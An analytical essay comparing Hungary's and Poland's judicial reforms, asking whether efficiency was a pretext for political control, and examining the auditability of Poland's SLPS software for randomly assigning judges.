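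In a statement that Lexploria reproduces, judges had estimated that the courts would have to reassign nearly 40,000 cases to other judges, which could delay tens of thousands of litigants by several years. These judges opposed the measure, and their estimate may be too high, but even a tenth of it would be almost a hundred times the number of cases that Handó transferred in 2012. Anyone whose main concern was speed would at least have phased the change in.

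The Constitutional Court annulled the new age limit for judges on 16 July 2012, but the head of state had signed the dismissals nine days earlier and they remained in force. Handó invited the judges to sue in the labour courts, then appealed when they won, because she disagreed with the courts' reasoning. The Venice Commission suggested using reinstated judges to relieve the Budapest courts instead of transferring cases elsewhere. Hungarian officials answered that automatic reinstatement was impossible, partly because new judges had taken their posts.

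The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the age limit in November 2012, in case C-286/12, which the European Commission had brought under the EU's ban on age discrimination. Hungary said it wanted the same retirement age across the public service and a more balanced age structure that would open careers to younger lawyers. The judges agreed that both aims could be legitimate and then examined whether the age limit served them.

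On the first aim, judges had been entitled to expect that they could work until 70, and the law gave them no time to prepare for a sharp fall in income. Hungary was also raising the general pension age from 62 to 65, but over eight years from 2014, and it could not explain why the change for judges had to happen within one year. On the second aim, eight age groups would leave in 2012 and only one in 2013, so recruitment would surge and then slow sharply. Young lawyers in 2012 would benefit at the expense of those who came a few years later, and the age structure would not stay balanced.

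The court tested whether the measure fitted its stated purpose, which judges can do from the text of a law and simple arithmetic. It did not need to make a finding about independence or hidden motives, and it made none. A poor fit is good evidence of pretext but not proof, since governments also pass badly designed laws for honest reasons. In 2013 Hungary's parliament set a new retirement age of 65, phased in over ten years. Poland's 2017 reform included a similar cut in judges' retirement age.

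The same reform removed András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, three and a half years before his term ended. Baka had publicly criticised the plans, including the new retirement age. The government said the Supreme Court was becoming the Kúria and needed a new head. The law also required the new head to have served five years as a judge in Hungary, and Baka's seventeen years on the European Court of Human Rights did not count. In 2016 that court's Grand Chamber found that his criticism had prompted the dismissal. This is the best-established case of pretext in the reform, although the pretext was not faster courts.

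### Fast courts and weak safeguards

In December 2018 parliament voted to create a separate system of administrative courts for disputes with the state, including those over elections, taxes, procurement and access to information. These are largely the politically sensitive cases that Vincze says a government most needs to control. Ministers defended the plan by citing Hungary's pre-communist administrative court and similar courts in countries such as Germany and France. Delay was a weak argument for the plan, since Hungary already decided administrative cases faster than most EU countries.

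The justice minister would have had a large role in budgets and appointments. In its 2019 opinion, the Venice Commission was most troubled that the minister could change the judges' ranking of candidates without giving reasons, and that rejected candidates had no recourse. Parliament had curbed similar discretion held by the NJO president only a few years before. The government suspended the plan in May 2019 and later abandoned it. The comparison with Germany had some force, since specialist courts can be a sensible reform, but it did not explain why the minister needed to make the final decision on who became a judge.

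The European Commission's annual rule-of-law reports, which began in 2020, repeatedly found that Hungarian courts handled cases quickly and were highly digitalised. They also raised persistent concerns about judicial independence, including the National Judicial Council's difficulty in acting as a counterweight to the NJO president, the appointment of the Kúria's president, and how courts allocated cases. In 2023 Orbán's government strengthened the council because the EU had made this a condition for releasing frozen funds.

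The good results on speed show that a country can score well on speed and digital services while its judges lack safeguards against pressure. Figures on how long cases take therefore do not answer criticism of the courts' independence. The results also do not vindicate the 2012 reform, because fifty-five transfers in two years cannot explain how quickly a national court system works a decade later, and Handó's own figures suggest that many courts outside Budapest had light workloads to begin with. Nor do the results show that the government's concern with efficiency was false.

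### A new majority with the same powers

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 after sixteen years in office. Péter Magyar, whose centre-right party Tisza won its own two-thirds majority, had promised to dismiss Orbán's appointees, as ICTJ's *Hungary’s Parliament Votes to Remove Orban-Appointed President from Office* (2026) recounts. His measures involve no software, and he did not present them as a way to save time or money. This section includes them because they use the same tools that Fidesz used in 2011, and a fair test has to treat both governments alike.

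Magyar first sought to remove the president, Tamás Sulyok, whose term ran until March 2029. The office is mostly ceremonial, but the president can send laws to the Constitutional Court for review. Magyar called Sulyok "Orbán's puppet", and supporters of the new government feared that he would obstruct its programme, according to PBS's *Hungarian Prime Minister Magyar to amend constitution to remove President Sulyok*. Sulyok refused to resign. Magyar chose to remove him by constitutional amendment, saying he would avoid impeachment to preserve the dignity of the office, as JURIST's *Hungary PM threatens to remove president by amending constitution* (2026) reported.

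Parliament passed the amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6. Fidesz boycotted the session and called the measure an "unprecedented attack on democracy", according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). One sentence of the amendment, which Sulyok signed, ended his mandate on the day after it took effect. The amendment also set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which forced out the court's president, Péter Polt, an Orbán ally and former chief prosecutor.

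Insight Hungary's *Sulyok signs law ending his term in office* (2026) quotes Magyar as writing that the changes restored "the certainty that power can be constrained". The argument for the amendment is that Orbán's majority gave loyalists long terms so that they would outlast an election. If they were never independent, removing them takes no independence away. Magyar had also announced his plan before the vote, so he has a better claim to a mandate than a government that reveals its plans afterwards.

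Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objected that the plan was rushed, lacked due process and recalled the Fidesz era. Sulyok argued that it made the presidency more vulnerable to whichever majority holds parliament, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's president signs constitutional amendment ending his own mandate*. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but any future government with two-thirds of the seats can now cite the precedent. The editors' summary in Jaraczewski's *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (2026) calls the dismissals "perilous but necessary".

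Like the 2011 age limit, the new one for constitutional judges is a general rule whose most prominent effect was to remove a particular person. It differs in that it restores a limit Hungary used to have, is set at 70 rather than 62, and applies to a single court. But it took effect without a long transition, and a majority that just wanted a better rule could have applied it only to future appointments.

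Hungarian judges had little chance to rule on any of this. A related case reached the Constitutional Court in June, but seven of its members asked to step aside because of conflicts of interest, and its president took the case off the agenda, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

On 11 August parliament elected as head of state Baka, whom Orbán's majority had removed as Supreme Court president. He was the only candidate, and Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026) reports that he won 140 votes. He told parliament that he would safeguard constitutional checks and balances. His record makes him a credible defender of judicial independence, but he owes his new post to his predecessor's early dismissal.

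András Varga Zs. became president of the Kúria in 2021, when Orbán's majority elected him against the National Judicial Council's advice, although he had never been a judge in an ordinary court. On 2 December 2026 the council declined to accept his report on how he had filled judicial posts in 2025. Six of its fourteen elected members, acting as individual judges and not for the council, then asked Baka to examine whether Varga Zs. was unworthy of his office and to consider starting his removal. *Bírók kérik az államfőt, hogy vizsgálja meg Varga Zs. András kúriai elnök* (Haász, 2026) also reports that Amnesty International had accused Varga Zs. in November of twice appointing court leaders unlawfully.

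The Kúria called the council members' view irresponsible and arbitrary and said they were exceeding their powers, according to *A Kúria visszavágott a Varga Zs. András elnököt elmozdítani vágyó bíróknak* (Mohos, 2026). The next day, the two judges at the centre of Amnesty's complaint, whom Varga Zs. had promoted without a competition, gave up their leading posts. *Már tanácselnökké kinevezése másnapján lemondott Varga Zs. András egyik bizalmasa a Kúrián* (Haász, 2026) then reported that Varga Zs. had promoted a third judge, a confidant, on 10 November, who resigned the post a day later after an outcry inside the court.

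The formal case for removing Varga Zs. is stronger than the case against Sulyok. The complaint comes from judges and concerns specific appointments, and the resignations suggest that it has substance. Existing law also lets the head of state propose removal and parliament decide by a two-thirds majority. But the people running that procedure might not be impartial. Magyar has called Varga Zs. Orbán's "janissary", and Magyar's party has the votes to remove him. Baka would have to decide whether to act against the current head of the court he was forced to leave. Irregular promotions may also justify only a reprimand or new appointment rules, rather than dismissal.

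Removing Varga Zs. over the disputed appointments, after a proper hearing, would look very different from removing him because of who elected him. The choice of successor matters at least as much, since Tisza could fill the post without any other party's votes. Varga Zs. has called all the Kúria's judges to an extraordinary meeting on 9 December and asked them to come in their robes, according to Haász (2026). The court's press office says the agenda is not public.

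## Was efficiency the real reason for Poland's 2017 court reform?

Poland's right-wing governing party, Law and Justice, defended its court reform much as Hungary's government had defended its own six years earlier. The party had won the presidency and an absolute majority in parliament in 2015, and its justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, was also the prosecutor general. In July 2017 parliament passed three laws on the judiciary despite mass protests. President Andrzej Duda signed the law on the ordinary courts, which hear civil and criminal cases, but vetoed the laws on the Supreme Court and on the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes new judges. Parliament passed revised versions of the two vetoed laws that December.

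The 2017 law introduced the random draw of judges by the SLPS software. Its other main provisions, which required no software, gave the minister power over court presidents and older judges.

### Slow courts, low trust and steered cases

The fullest official account of the reasons is the Polish government's *White Paper on the Reform of the Polish Judiciary*, published in March 2018, a few weeks after the minister had finished replacing court presidents. Its main complaints were that courts were slow, that the public distrusted them and that senior judges could steer cases.

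The complaint about delay was largely right. In the first half of 2017, an average contested civil case in a district court, the lowest level, took almost 11 months, and a commercial case took more than 14. Litigants can file a formal complaint when a case takes too long. They filed 2,737 in 2008 and 16,466 in 2016, according to figures that a deputy justice minister, Dariusz Mazur (2025), sent to parliament under the next government. Courts upheld 549 of the complaints in 2008 and 1,838 in 2016.

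But Polish courts were not unusually slow for Europe. The Council of Europe estimated that a contested civil or commercial case took 203 days in 2014, which ranked Poland 13th in the EU. The government cited this figure but doubted it, because it probably included simple payment orders. Mazur's figures for civil cases of all kinds show a modest slowdown before the reform. The average length of a case rose from 3.6 months in 2008 to 4.6 in 2016 in district courts, and from 7.2 to 7.3 in regional courts, which hear larger claims.

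The government also argued that a shortage of judges could not be causing the delays, since only Germany had more judges in the EU. Poland may have had enough judges by European standards, but its justice ministry was adding to the delays by leaving posts empty. *It Starts with the Personnel* (Grabowska-Moroz and Szuleka, 2018), a study for the Polish watchdog the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, reports that the ministry stopped advertising vacancies around the middle of 2016 and that the National Council of the Judiciary protested that autumn. By June 2017 the courts had 697 vacant judicial posts, about 7 percent of the number of serving judges.

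Trust in the courts was low and had been for years. In 2017, 24 percent of Poles thought judges were independent in all or most of their rulings, up from 22 percent in 2012. But the survey question was about whether judges were free of external pressure. The government also cited the World Justice Project's index, in which one of Poland's lowest scores was for the courts' ability to constrain the government. Neither result is a reason to give a minister more power over the courts.

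The government was right that court officials could steer cases to particular judges. Until 2018 the head of a court division chose the judge in almost every trial. Criminal divisions had an alphabetical order, but the head could depart from it "if necessary". The White Paper has no figures on how often anyone abused this power. Its most relevant example is a 2012 telephone call between the president of the regional court in Gdańsk and a journalist he took for an official from the prime minister's office. They discussed how and when to settle a politically sensitive case. The judge was too willing to help the executive, so the example supports loosening the ties between court presidents and politicians.

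### Six months to replace court presidents

A Polish court president supervises the court's staff and monitors how quickly judges handle cases. Before the reform, the justice minister appointed the presidents of regional and appeal courts after asking the judges there for an opinion. If they objected, he needed the National Council of the Judiciary's approval. The president of the appeal court chose the district court presidents. The new law let the minister appoint all of them without consulting the judges. Until 12 February 2018, he could also dismiss any court president or vice-president without giving reasons or consulting anyone.

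According to the White Paper, the minister dismissed 69 presidents and 67 deputies (18.6 percent of the total). The ministry gave Grabowska-Moroz and Szuleka a figure of 149 dismissals. The government argued that replacing fewer than one in five was proportionate, and that the low share showed nobody had intended a purge. That is a fair point about scale, but the presidents who kept their posts knew that the minister could have removed them.

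Most of the court leaders whom the two researchers interviewed received the ministry's decision by fax, as a single backdated sentence without reasons. They had usually already heard the news, for instance by telephone or from the ministry's website. The ministry published short notices covering 81 courts and named the criteria behind the change for 43 of them. It usually cited one or two of the court's weakest results, without accounting for caseload or how many judges the court actually had. In mid-February 2018, after the last dismissals, the ministry told another organisation that it had not yet finished its ranking of courts.

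The ministry refused to send one court a judge on temporary transfer, dismissed the court's president, and then sent the same judge. Three interviewees had heard that people with ministry connections were approaching possible successors before parliament had passed the law. One new president, in a Kraków district court, had a disciplinary record that included unjustified delays.

The researchers interviewed twenty people who had lost their posts and found some of them through other interviewees, so their accounts of motive should be treated with caution. One interviewee's report that the new president had called the published reasons "just a pretext" is second-hand and anonymous. The unfinished ranking and the contents of the notices are better evidence that the ministry didn't choose whom to dismiss by measuring performance, because they do not depend on the interviews.

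After February 2018 the minister had to ask the National Council of the Judiciary for its opinion before dismissing a court president, and the council could block the dismissal by a two-thirds vote. But a December 2017 law gave the lower house of parliament, instead of judges, the power to elect fifteen of the council's twenty-five members. The governing majority therefore had a large say in who would check its own minister.

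### Retirement at the minister's discretion

The same law lowered judges' retirement age from 67 to 65 for men and 60 for women. Judges who wanted to stay on had to ask the minister. He was not bound by any criteria, and no court could review his decision. By the end of February 2018, 219 judges had applied, and the minister had granted 69 of the 130 requests he had considered.

The government said that younger judges would be more efficient and that the courts needed to be rid of people who had served the communist regime. Judges who had jailed opposition activists in the 1980s were indeed still sitting in 2018, but the ones the White Paper describes sat on the Supreme Court, which had a separate law. In the ordinary courts, a woman judge turning 60 in 2017 had been about 24 when martial law began in 1981. An age limit is a crude way to find collaborators, and this one let the minister keep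 any judge he chose. It also removed experienced judges when hundreds of posts were empty, as Hungary's had done in 2012.

The European Commission took Poland to the Court of Justice, which ruled in November 2019 in case C-192/18. The Dublin legal scholar Niels Kirst writes that the Commission challenged both the different retirement ages for men and women and the minister's power to grant extensions. The court agreed with the Commission on both. It rejected the argument that earlier retirement compensated women for disadvantages in their careers, since leaving sooner does not help a career. On the minister's power, the court went further than in its 2012 judgment on Hungary, which dealt only with age discrimination. According to EUbusiness, it found that the vague criteria, the lack of reasons and the lower age together gave reasonable grounds to suspect that the system was meant to let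 the minister remove some judges and keep others. The court had condemned similar rules for the Supreme Court that June, in case C-619/18.

Poland's foreign ministry replied that the ruling "applies to a historical state of play", according to Notes from Poland's *Polish judicial reform contrary to EU law, finds top European court* (2019). The rules had indeed changed in spring 2018, when parliament set the retirement age at 65 for both sexes and gave the National Council of the Judiciary the decision on extensions. But by then the minister had already decided many of the requests.

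### The random draw

SLPS began assigning judges to cases by lot in January 2018. The law also stopped court presidents from moving judges between divisions without their consent, except in special cases. The government's best argument was that a minister who appointed court presidents could no longer influence a verdict through them, because they could no longer pick the judge or punish one with a transfer. The Council of Europe had recommended assigning cases by lot or a similar automatic system in 1994. *The Reforms of the Judiciary in Poland* (Zych, Chudziński et al., 2018), a book defending the reform from the conservative legal institute Ordo Iuris, lists the draw first among the reform's basic assumptions.

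The argument holds only if the minister can't influence the draw, but his own ministry ran the program. The law also gave the ministry new powers over the copyright in the courts' computer systems. Court presidents kept other means of pressure, such as the power of new presidents to dismiss the heads of divisions during their first six months.

### Did the courts get faster?

The table combines two kinds of official figures on the length of first-instance cases. Mazur gives the average duration, in months, of all civil cases. The Council of Europe estimates duration in days by comparing the number of pending cases with the number resolved in a year.

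| First-instance cases | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil, district courts (months, Mazur) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Civil, regional courts (months, Mazur) | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| Contested civil and commercial (days, Council of Europe) | – | 225 | 232 | 270 | 330 | 360 |
| Administrative (days, Council of Europe) | – | 143 | 121 | 123 | 151 | 134 |

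The White Paper put the length of contested civil cases in district courts at almost 11 months. They took 17 months in 2022 and 16.46 in 2025, according to figures Mazur (2026) gave parliament in May. Commercial cases in district courts took just over 14 months before the reform, 17.8 in the first half of 2023 and 16 a year later. Those later figures come from the Ministerstwo Sprawiedliwości, the justice ministry, and leave out time spent in mediation, so the real increase is probably larger. Criminal cases took 70 days in 2024, against an EU median of 128, but the Council of Europe's series for them starts too late to compare with the years before 2017.

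The evidence for the first year after the reform is mixed. The Council of Europe's estimate for contested cases rose from 232 days to 273 in 2018, while Mazur's average for district courts fell slightly. Over any longer period, none of these measures for the ordinary courts improved on 2016.

The pandemic explains part of this. Durations rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, then partly came back down in district courts. But across the EU, efficiency was back to 2019 levels by 2024, according to eucrim's *2026 EU Justice Scoreboard* (2026). Polish contested civil cases still took 90 days longer in 2024 than in 2019.

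Lawsuits over Swiss-franc mortgages are a stronger explanation for delays in the higher courts. Polish banks had lent in francs or linked loans to the franc, and after 2020 borrowers sued in huge numbers to escape the contracts. Civil and commercial appeals reaching the appeal courts rose from 17,494 in 2020 to 59,799 in 2025, while the number of judges hearing them grew by only 15 percent. Regional courts hear these cases first, which probably accounts for much of the rise in their case times to 10.2 months in 2024. The ministry moved district judges up to help, so the lowest courts lost capacity as well. No reform in 2017 could have prevented this. New contested cases of all kinds fell from 3.52 per hundred inhabitants in 2017 to 2.79 in 2024, according to the Council of Europe, so a general rise in litigation isn't the reason.

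The reform itself caused some delay, if the current ministry is right. Because parliament had taken over the choice of the council that nominates judges, litigants challenged judges appointed through it, and higher courts overturned some of their rulings. In April, Mazur (2026) listed the challenges and the overturned rulings among the causes of delay. He speaks for a government that opposes the reform, but European and Polish courts had also found fault with the council. Frequent changes in the law may have added to the delay. Aktywni Obywatele's *Koszty reformy* (2022) counts more than 25 amendments to the rules on the justice system since 2016.

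Donald Tusk's coalition, which took office in December 2023, has also left judicial posts empty. It stopped advertising them because it regards the council as unlawfully composed, and 597 posts for judges and trainee judges were vacant in mid-2025. Unlike Ziobro's ministry in 2016, it has stated its reason openly, but the effect on people waiting for a judgment is the same. The backlog in all courts grew from 3.4 million cases in 2023 to 4.4 million in 2025, which the ministry blames on franc loans, electronic payment claims and land-register work. The ministry also still counts filling court presidencies among its tasks.

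Administrative courts offer a rough comparison, because the 2017 law didn't reorganise them and the justice minister doesn't appoint their presidents. They went through the same pandemic, and in 2024 their cases took 134 days against an EU median of 327. But they had no franc loan cases, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reform.

### Elected control of an unaccountable profession

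The reform can be defended as a way to make judges accountable, whether or not it made courts faster. Judges controlled appointments and promotions, judged one another's misconduct and answered to no one voters could remove. Of 322 disciplinary proceedings between 2013 and 2016, fifty ended without a penalty for reasons other than acquittal, such as missed deadlines. It took a year to lift the immunity of one appeal judge whom prosecutors wanted to charge with theft. The White Paper also argues that court presidents who needed their colleagues' support to be appointed hesitated to make changes that would annoy them. *Recydywa liberalnej jurystokracji* (2025), from the conservative Hungarian institute Alapjogokért Központ, calls the old system a "juristocracy" and says the 2015 elections gave the government a mandate to change it.

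Judges had some of the same complaints. In a 2017 survey only about a third of them believed that promotions depended purely on merit.

*Rise and Fall of Judicial Self-Government in Poland*, a 2018 law article, makes the critics' case that the reform moved control of the courts to one politician, the justice minister. He also ran the prosecution service, which is a party to nearly every criminal trial. An elected minister could have taken responsibility for slow courts and still published his criteria, given reasons and let a court review his decisions. Deputy minister Łukasz Piebiak rejected the comparison with democratic institutions when he defended the law in parliament: "There's no democracy in management; there's only one manager." This is a coherent argument for control rather than for speed.

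The order in which the government acted is also hard to reconcile with speed as the main aim. It wrote in the White Paper that shortening trials required, "above all", a reform of procedure. The ministry proposed that reform only in November 2017, two months after it began dismissing court presidents, and was still consulting on it the following March. Parliament changed the procedure in 2019, and the current ministry is preparing to repeal parts of that law as defective or ineffective. Filling the vacant posts would have needed no legislation.

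The later delays can't prove bad faith, since a sincere reform could also have failed and the franc cases would have burdened any government. The 2017 dismissals and retirement rules are stronger evidence, because control over personnel explains them better than efficiency does. The random draw fits that explanation less well. It answered a real complaint and took a power away from the court presidents whom the minister had just appointed, though it gave the job of choosing judges to a program that his ministry ran.

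## Who controls the software that assigns Polish judges, and can anyone check it?

SLPS still assigns cases in Poland's district, regional and appeal courts. It is fixed-rule software with a random number generator and no AI. The Supreme Court and the administrative courts do not use it. Most of the disagreement is about the lists and settings used in the draw, and whether an outsider could tell an honest draw from a rigged one.

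### From the clerk's desk to the draw report

*Digitalising Justice* (Wachowiec and Kalisz, 2025), a background study for the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, gives the fullest description of SLPS in daily use. Wachowiec and Kalisz interviewed two technical experts, two judges and a lawyer about the system. These interviews can explain how a procedure works, but five are too few to show how common a problem is.

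Court staff register and categorize each new case. They also update the data on judges, including who is away and how much work each judge has. Every judge has an allocation coefficient, the share of a normal caseload that he or she should receive. For example, a judge who also manages part of the court might have a coefficient of 50 percent.

The program then applies these figures and distribution rules that differ between courts, and the random number generator picks a name. Eligible judges do not always have equal chances, because the program is also meant to even out their workloads. The parties can retrieve a report on the draw from the courts' Information Portal, a website for litigants, although the lawyer said many do not know how.

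Caseloads even out poorly in small courts. One of the judges, who also has a management role, recalled a trainer saying that the evening-out takes effect at around 500 cases, but the judge's own division receives about 100 a year. Even with no wrongdoing, if five judges share 100 cases by pure chance, the busiest will typically get about 25 and the least busy about 15.

If SLPS fails, staff can still assign cases by hand. But the old rules for doing so lapsed when SLPS was introduced, and one judge says it is unclear what procedure now applies. An outage would therefore let someone in the court choose which judge gets a case, which SLPS was meant to prevent.

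### Who can change what

The justice minister controls both the rules of the draw and the program that applies them. The minister issues the regulation that contains the rules. A private company developed the program after winning a government tender. The ministry owns the source code and pays outside contractors to maintain and update it, one technical expert told Wachowiec and Kalisz. A ministry team monitors the system and corrects errors, and version 1.18 was in development in May 2025.

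Court staff can also influence the draw, because they enter the case categories and the judges' absences and workloads. An IT expert who had worked on the system's development warned that someone could exploit errors in manual data entry to manipulate the draw. A court president might therefore be able to steer a case without help from the Ministry of Justice.

Outside checks are weak. Poland's audit office, NIK, can examine whether the ministry's work is lawful, reliable and economical, but Wachowiec and Kalisz write that its audits are irregular. The data protection office steps in only when someone mishandles personal data. The ministry did not consult judges or lawyers while planning SLPS, and it did not assess the system's effects on the right to a fair trial.

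A thorough audit of the ministry could find missing tests, wasted money or too many people with administrator passwords. But to confirm that a particular judge got a particular case by chance, auditors would need to rerun the draw. One IT expert in the study says nobody can do that, because a single draw is "completely unverifiable, unauditable".

### Four years in court for 46 pages

The Moje Państwo Foundation, a Polish transparency group, had to sue the justice ministry to find out how the program chose judges. Its *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) recounts the lawsuit, which took four years.

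The dispute was over whether the algorithm was public information or just a technical detail. The Supreme Administrative Court ruled that a step-by-step description of how SLPS selects a judge is public information. It reasoned that the procedure directly affects the people whose cases the courts hear, and that this is still true when a computer carries it out. The judges wrote that "the technical nature of this information is due solely to technological progress."

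That reasoning would apply to any legal procedure that moves into software. Rules about who hears a case used to be text that citizens could read or ask for. If the ministry had won, moving the same kind of rules into a program would have made them secret, although no law said they should be.

The ministry then published 46 pages of text and diagrams, but no source code. The Foundation asked an engineer, Jan Żankowski, to read the document, and he judged that a programmer could write a working version of the algorithm from it. He found some gaps, including missing diagrams of the database tables and an unexplained parameter called "HolidaysFrom".

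Publishing the source code would not settle his larger worries. The ministry could publish one program and run a slightly different one. Someone could repeat a draw until it produced the name they wanted, or the random number generator might not be quite random. A mention of an "Exclude from the draw" slider also disturbed him, and he asked who operates it and under what rules.

Żankowski proposed publishing the inputs to the draw, such as the list of judges and their coefficients, and taking the randomness from a source outside the ministry's control, like the day's lottery numbers or share prices. Anyone with the published rules could then repeat a draw and compare the result.

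This explains why Wachowiec and Kalisz could still call the algorithm "undisclosed" in 2025, four years after the ministry published its description. They were wrong if they meant that no description existed, but the published one covers what the program should do, and a litigant cannot use it to find out what the program did in her case. The lawyer they interviewed wanted training on how the draw works, and lawyers had received none. By September 2021 the Foundation had started a second lawsuit, for a report on every draw made up to then.

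### What interference could achieve

Suppose a court division has ten judges, each equally likely to be assigned a case, and the person who runs the system wants the case to go to one of three particular judges. A fair draw picks one of those three 30 percent of the time.

Suppose someone who can manipulate the draw favours three of the ten judges in it. If they can secretly run the draw three times and keep the best result, they fail only when all three draws pick someone else, so their chance of success is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If they instead exclude four of the other seven judges, three of the remaining six are favoured and the chance is 50 percent. Doing both raises it to about 88 percent.

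Panels of three decide by majority, so two favoured judges are enough to control the result. If three of ten judges are favoured, 22 of the 120 possible panels include at least two of them, so a fully random draw produces a favoured majority 18 percent of the time. If the program draws only one judge and a manager is free to pick the other two, the manager can choose two favoured judges every time.

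| How the court chooses the judges | Chance that a favoured judge leads the case | Chance of a favoured majority on a panel of three |
|---|---|---|
| One fair draw | 30% | 18% |
| Best of three hidden draws | 66% | 46% |
| One draw after excluding four other judges | 50% | 50% |
| Best of three hidden draws after excluding four others | 88% | 88% |
| One judge drawn fairly, two picked by a manager | 30% | up to 100% |

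Each figure assumes that the person interfering is aiming for that particular result. The example also assumes that a favoured judge will rule as the manipulator wants. This overstates the manipulator's influence, because a judge whom a minister likes may still rule against the minister.

Hidden redraws would be very hard to detect statistically. Suppose the division handles 200 cases a year, and someone redraws only the five that matter politically. The three favoured judges would lead 60 cases on average without the redraws and just under 62 with them, but chance alone commonly moves the total by six or seven in either direction. Even the complete list of draws that the Foundation sued for would expose the redraws only if it included the discarded results.

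An exclusion leaves more traces, because a judge wrongly listed as on sick leave knows she was at work that day. A manager's choice is easiest to notice, because a named person made it and colleagues can ask why.

### Known faults and suspected steering

In 2021 the system wrongly classed some judges as new, and cases went to the wrong judges as a result. Wachowiec and Kalisz found this in only one court, and it affected one of the judges they interviewed. The fault was serious for the people waiting in that judge's queue, but nobody has suggested that it was deliberate.

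It also shows how much a single field in a judge's record can matter. A new judge has no cases, so a program that evens out workloads will presumably assign that judge more than usual. Something similar might explain the Warsaw draw that gave 56 cases to one judge, which would almost never happen if every judge had equal odds.

Other faults concern how the ministry built and ran the system. The ministry has no long-term plan for monitoring results. One of its IT experts, who had only recently joined, could not say whether users had ever been trained. SLPS also uses reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots, which an outside analyst thought inappropriate for a state system because of the data it might give Google. This privacy concern is reasonable, but it has no obvious bearing on which judge is assigned to a case.

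The evidence that anyone has steered assignments is much weaker. Press reports in 2021 described SLPS assigning the same judge several times in politically sensitive trials of the same person. The lawyer in the study said it would look suspicious if one client had 30 very similar cases and the same judge drew five to eight of them.

Chance produces more of these coincidences than people expect. If 30 cases go to ten equally eligible judges, at least one judge will get five or more of them over nine times in ten. At least one judge will get eight or more about 8 percent of the time, so that result would deserve a closer look. If one politician has four cases before the same ten judges, there is an even chance that at least two will go to the same judge. The chance that all four will is one in a thousand.

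These calculations require the number of eligible judges and their coefficients on the day of each draw. Outsiders do not have those figures, so they can neither confirm nor dismiss the suspicion. That is itself a flaw, because if a system is fair, it should be possible to show that it is.

Żurek was better placed than anyone to prove his allegation of manipulation. By October 2025 his coalition had run the ministry for nearly two years and had the source code and whatever logs exist, but he cited no record of an altered draw. If no one can tell from the logs what happened, Law and Justice built a bad system, but by then Żurek's coalition was responsible for repairing it.

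Even so, judges and court managers in the study generally preferred SLPS to assignment by hand, because it removes personal influence and shares out work more fairly. An independent technical expert agreed that individuals now find it harder to affect who hears a case. The lawyers were divided. The judges' preference makes sense even if the critics are right about the ministry, since every division head could choose judges daily under the old system. SLPS took that discretion away from hundreds of people. The remaining risk of interference is smaller, but it comes from a few people whom nobody outside can check.

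### One judge drawn, two chosen

Żurek's remedy was a September 2025 regulation under which SLPS draws only the rapporteur, the judge who leads the case. Besides the alleged manipulation, he complained that SLPS had caused "chaos", according to 300polityka. The change may also have a practical reason, since three judges drawn separately have different calendars, and a trial can't start until all of them are free.

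The regulation does not fit his allegation very well. If somebody in the ministry can decide who gets which case, that person can still choose the rapporteur, who usually has the most influence on the judgment. The change protects only the other two seats, by letting a manager, the head of the court division, choose the judges for them. Publishing the inputs and logs of each draw would have addressed the allegation more directly.

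How much power the division head gains depends on the procedure, which Żurek promised would be clear. If a court decides in advance that the next two judges on an alphabetical list always join the rapporteur, the division head has no choice to make. The average chance of a favoured majority then falls back to 18 percent, as long as the order of the list is unrelated to who is favoured. If the head may also consider experience or availability, the chance could approach 100 percent. That would resemble the procedure criminal divisions used before 2018, which Law and Justice rightly criticised.

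The division head may not be independent of the minister either. The court president appoints division heads, and under the 2017 law the minister appoints court presidents. A minister could therefore influence the choice of two panel members through appointments, without access to the software. This does not mean that Żurek intended to do so, but the regulation will also be available to his successors.

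Conservative critics objected at once. The Hungarian institute Alapjogokért Központ devoted a chapter of *Suwerenność narodu vs. liberalna jurystokracja* (2025) to the "liquidation" of random allocation and the manipulation of panels in criminal cases. "Liquidation" overstates the change, because SLPS still draws the rapporteur. But Law and Justice's best defence of the draw was that court presidents appointed by a minister could no longer pick the judges, and that argument counts against a regulation that lets the presidents' subordinates pick two of the three.

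Opponents challenged the regulation before the Constitutional Tribunal, which reviews whether laws and regulations comply with the constitution. The applicants included the National Council of the Judiciary, most of whose members parliament had elected under the December 2017 law. Three judges ruled on the case, U 4/25, on 12 November 2025. The heading of the Constitutional Tribunal's *The Minister of Justice’s Regulation amending the Regulation on the Rules* (2025) describes the matter as "a departure from the statutory mechanism of allocating cases to judges".

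The legal objection is that a Polish statute orders courts to assign cases by draw, and a minister cannot override a statute by regulation. A defender of Żurek could answer that the statute covers only the choice of the judge responsible for a case, not the rest of the panel. The outcome depends on what "assigning a case" means, an ordinary question of interpretation that a trusted court could settle.

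Poland has no constitutional court that both sides trust. In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union found that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal is not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. Newsday reported that the finding was based on how three of the Tribunal's judges and its president were appointed under Law and Justice. In *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*, Jaraczewski and Pech (2026) ask whether the EU court should have taken the Tribunal's decisions seriously at all.

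The finding gives Żurek a respectable reason to disregard the Tribunal, but a badly appointed tribunal can still be right that his regulation conflicts with a statute. The EU case was about the Tribunal's status, not how Polish courts form their panels. Żurek's plan should also be judged on its merits, whoever attacks it.

The dispute over the Tribunal has continued. In September 2026 it ruled that the Court of Justice has no right to assess whether Polish judges were properly appointed, according to Rzeczpospolita's *TK uderza w TSUE. Europejski Trybunał nie może oceniać statusu polskich sędziów* (2026). Ordinary courts can do part of the Tribunal's work of reviewing regulations. The constitution binds Polish judges to statutes but not to ministerial regulations, so a panel may refuse to apply a regulation it thinks unlawful. Different courts could easily reach different conclusions about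 the same regulation.

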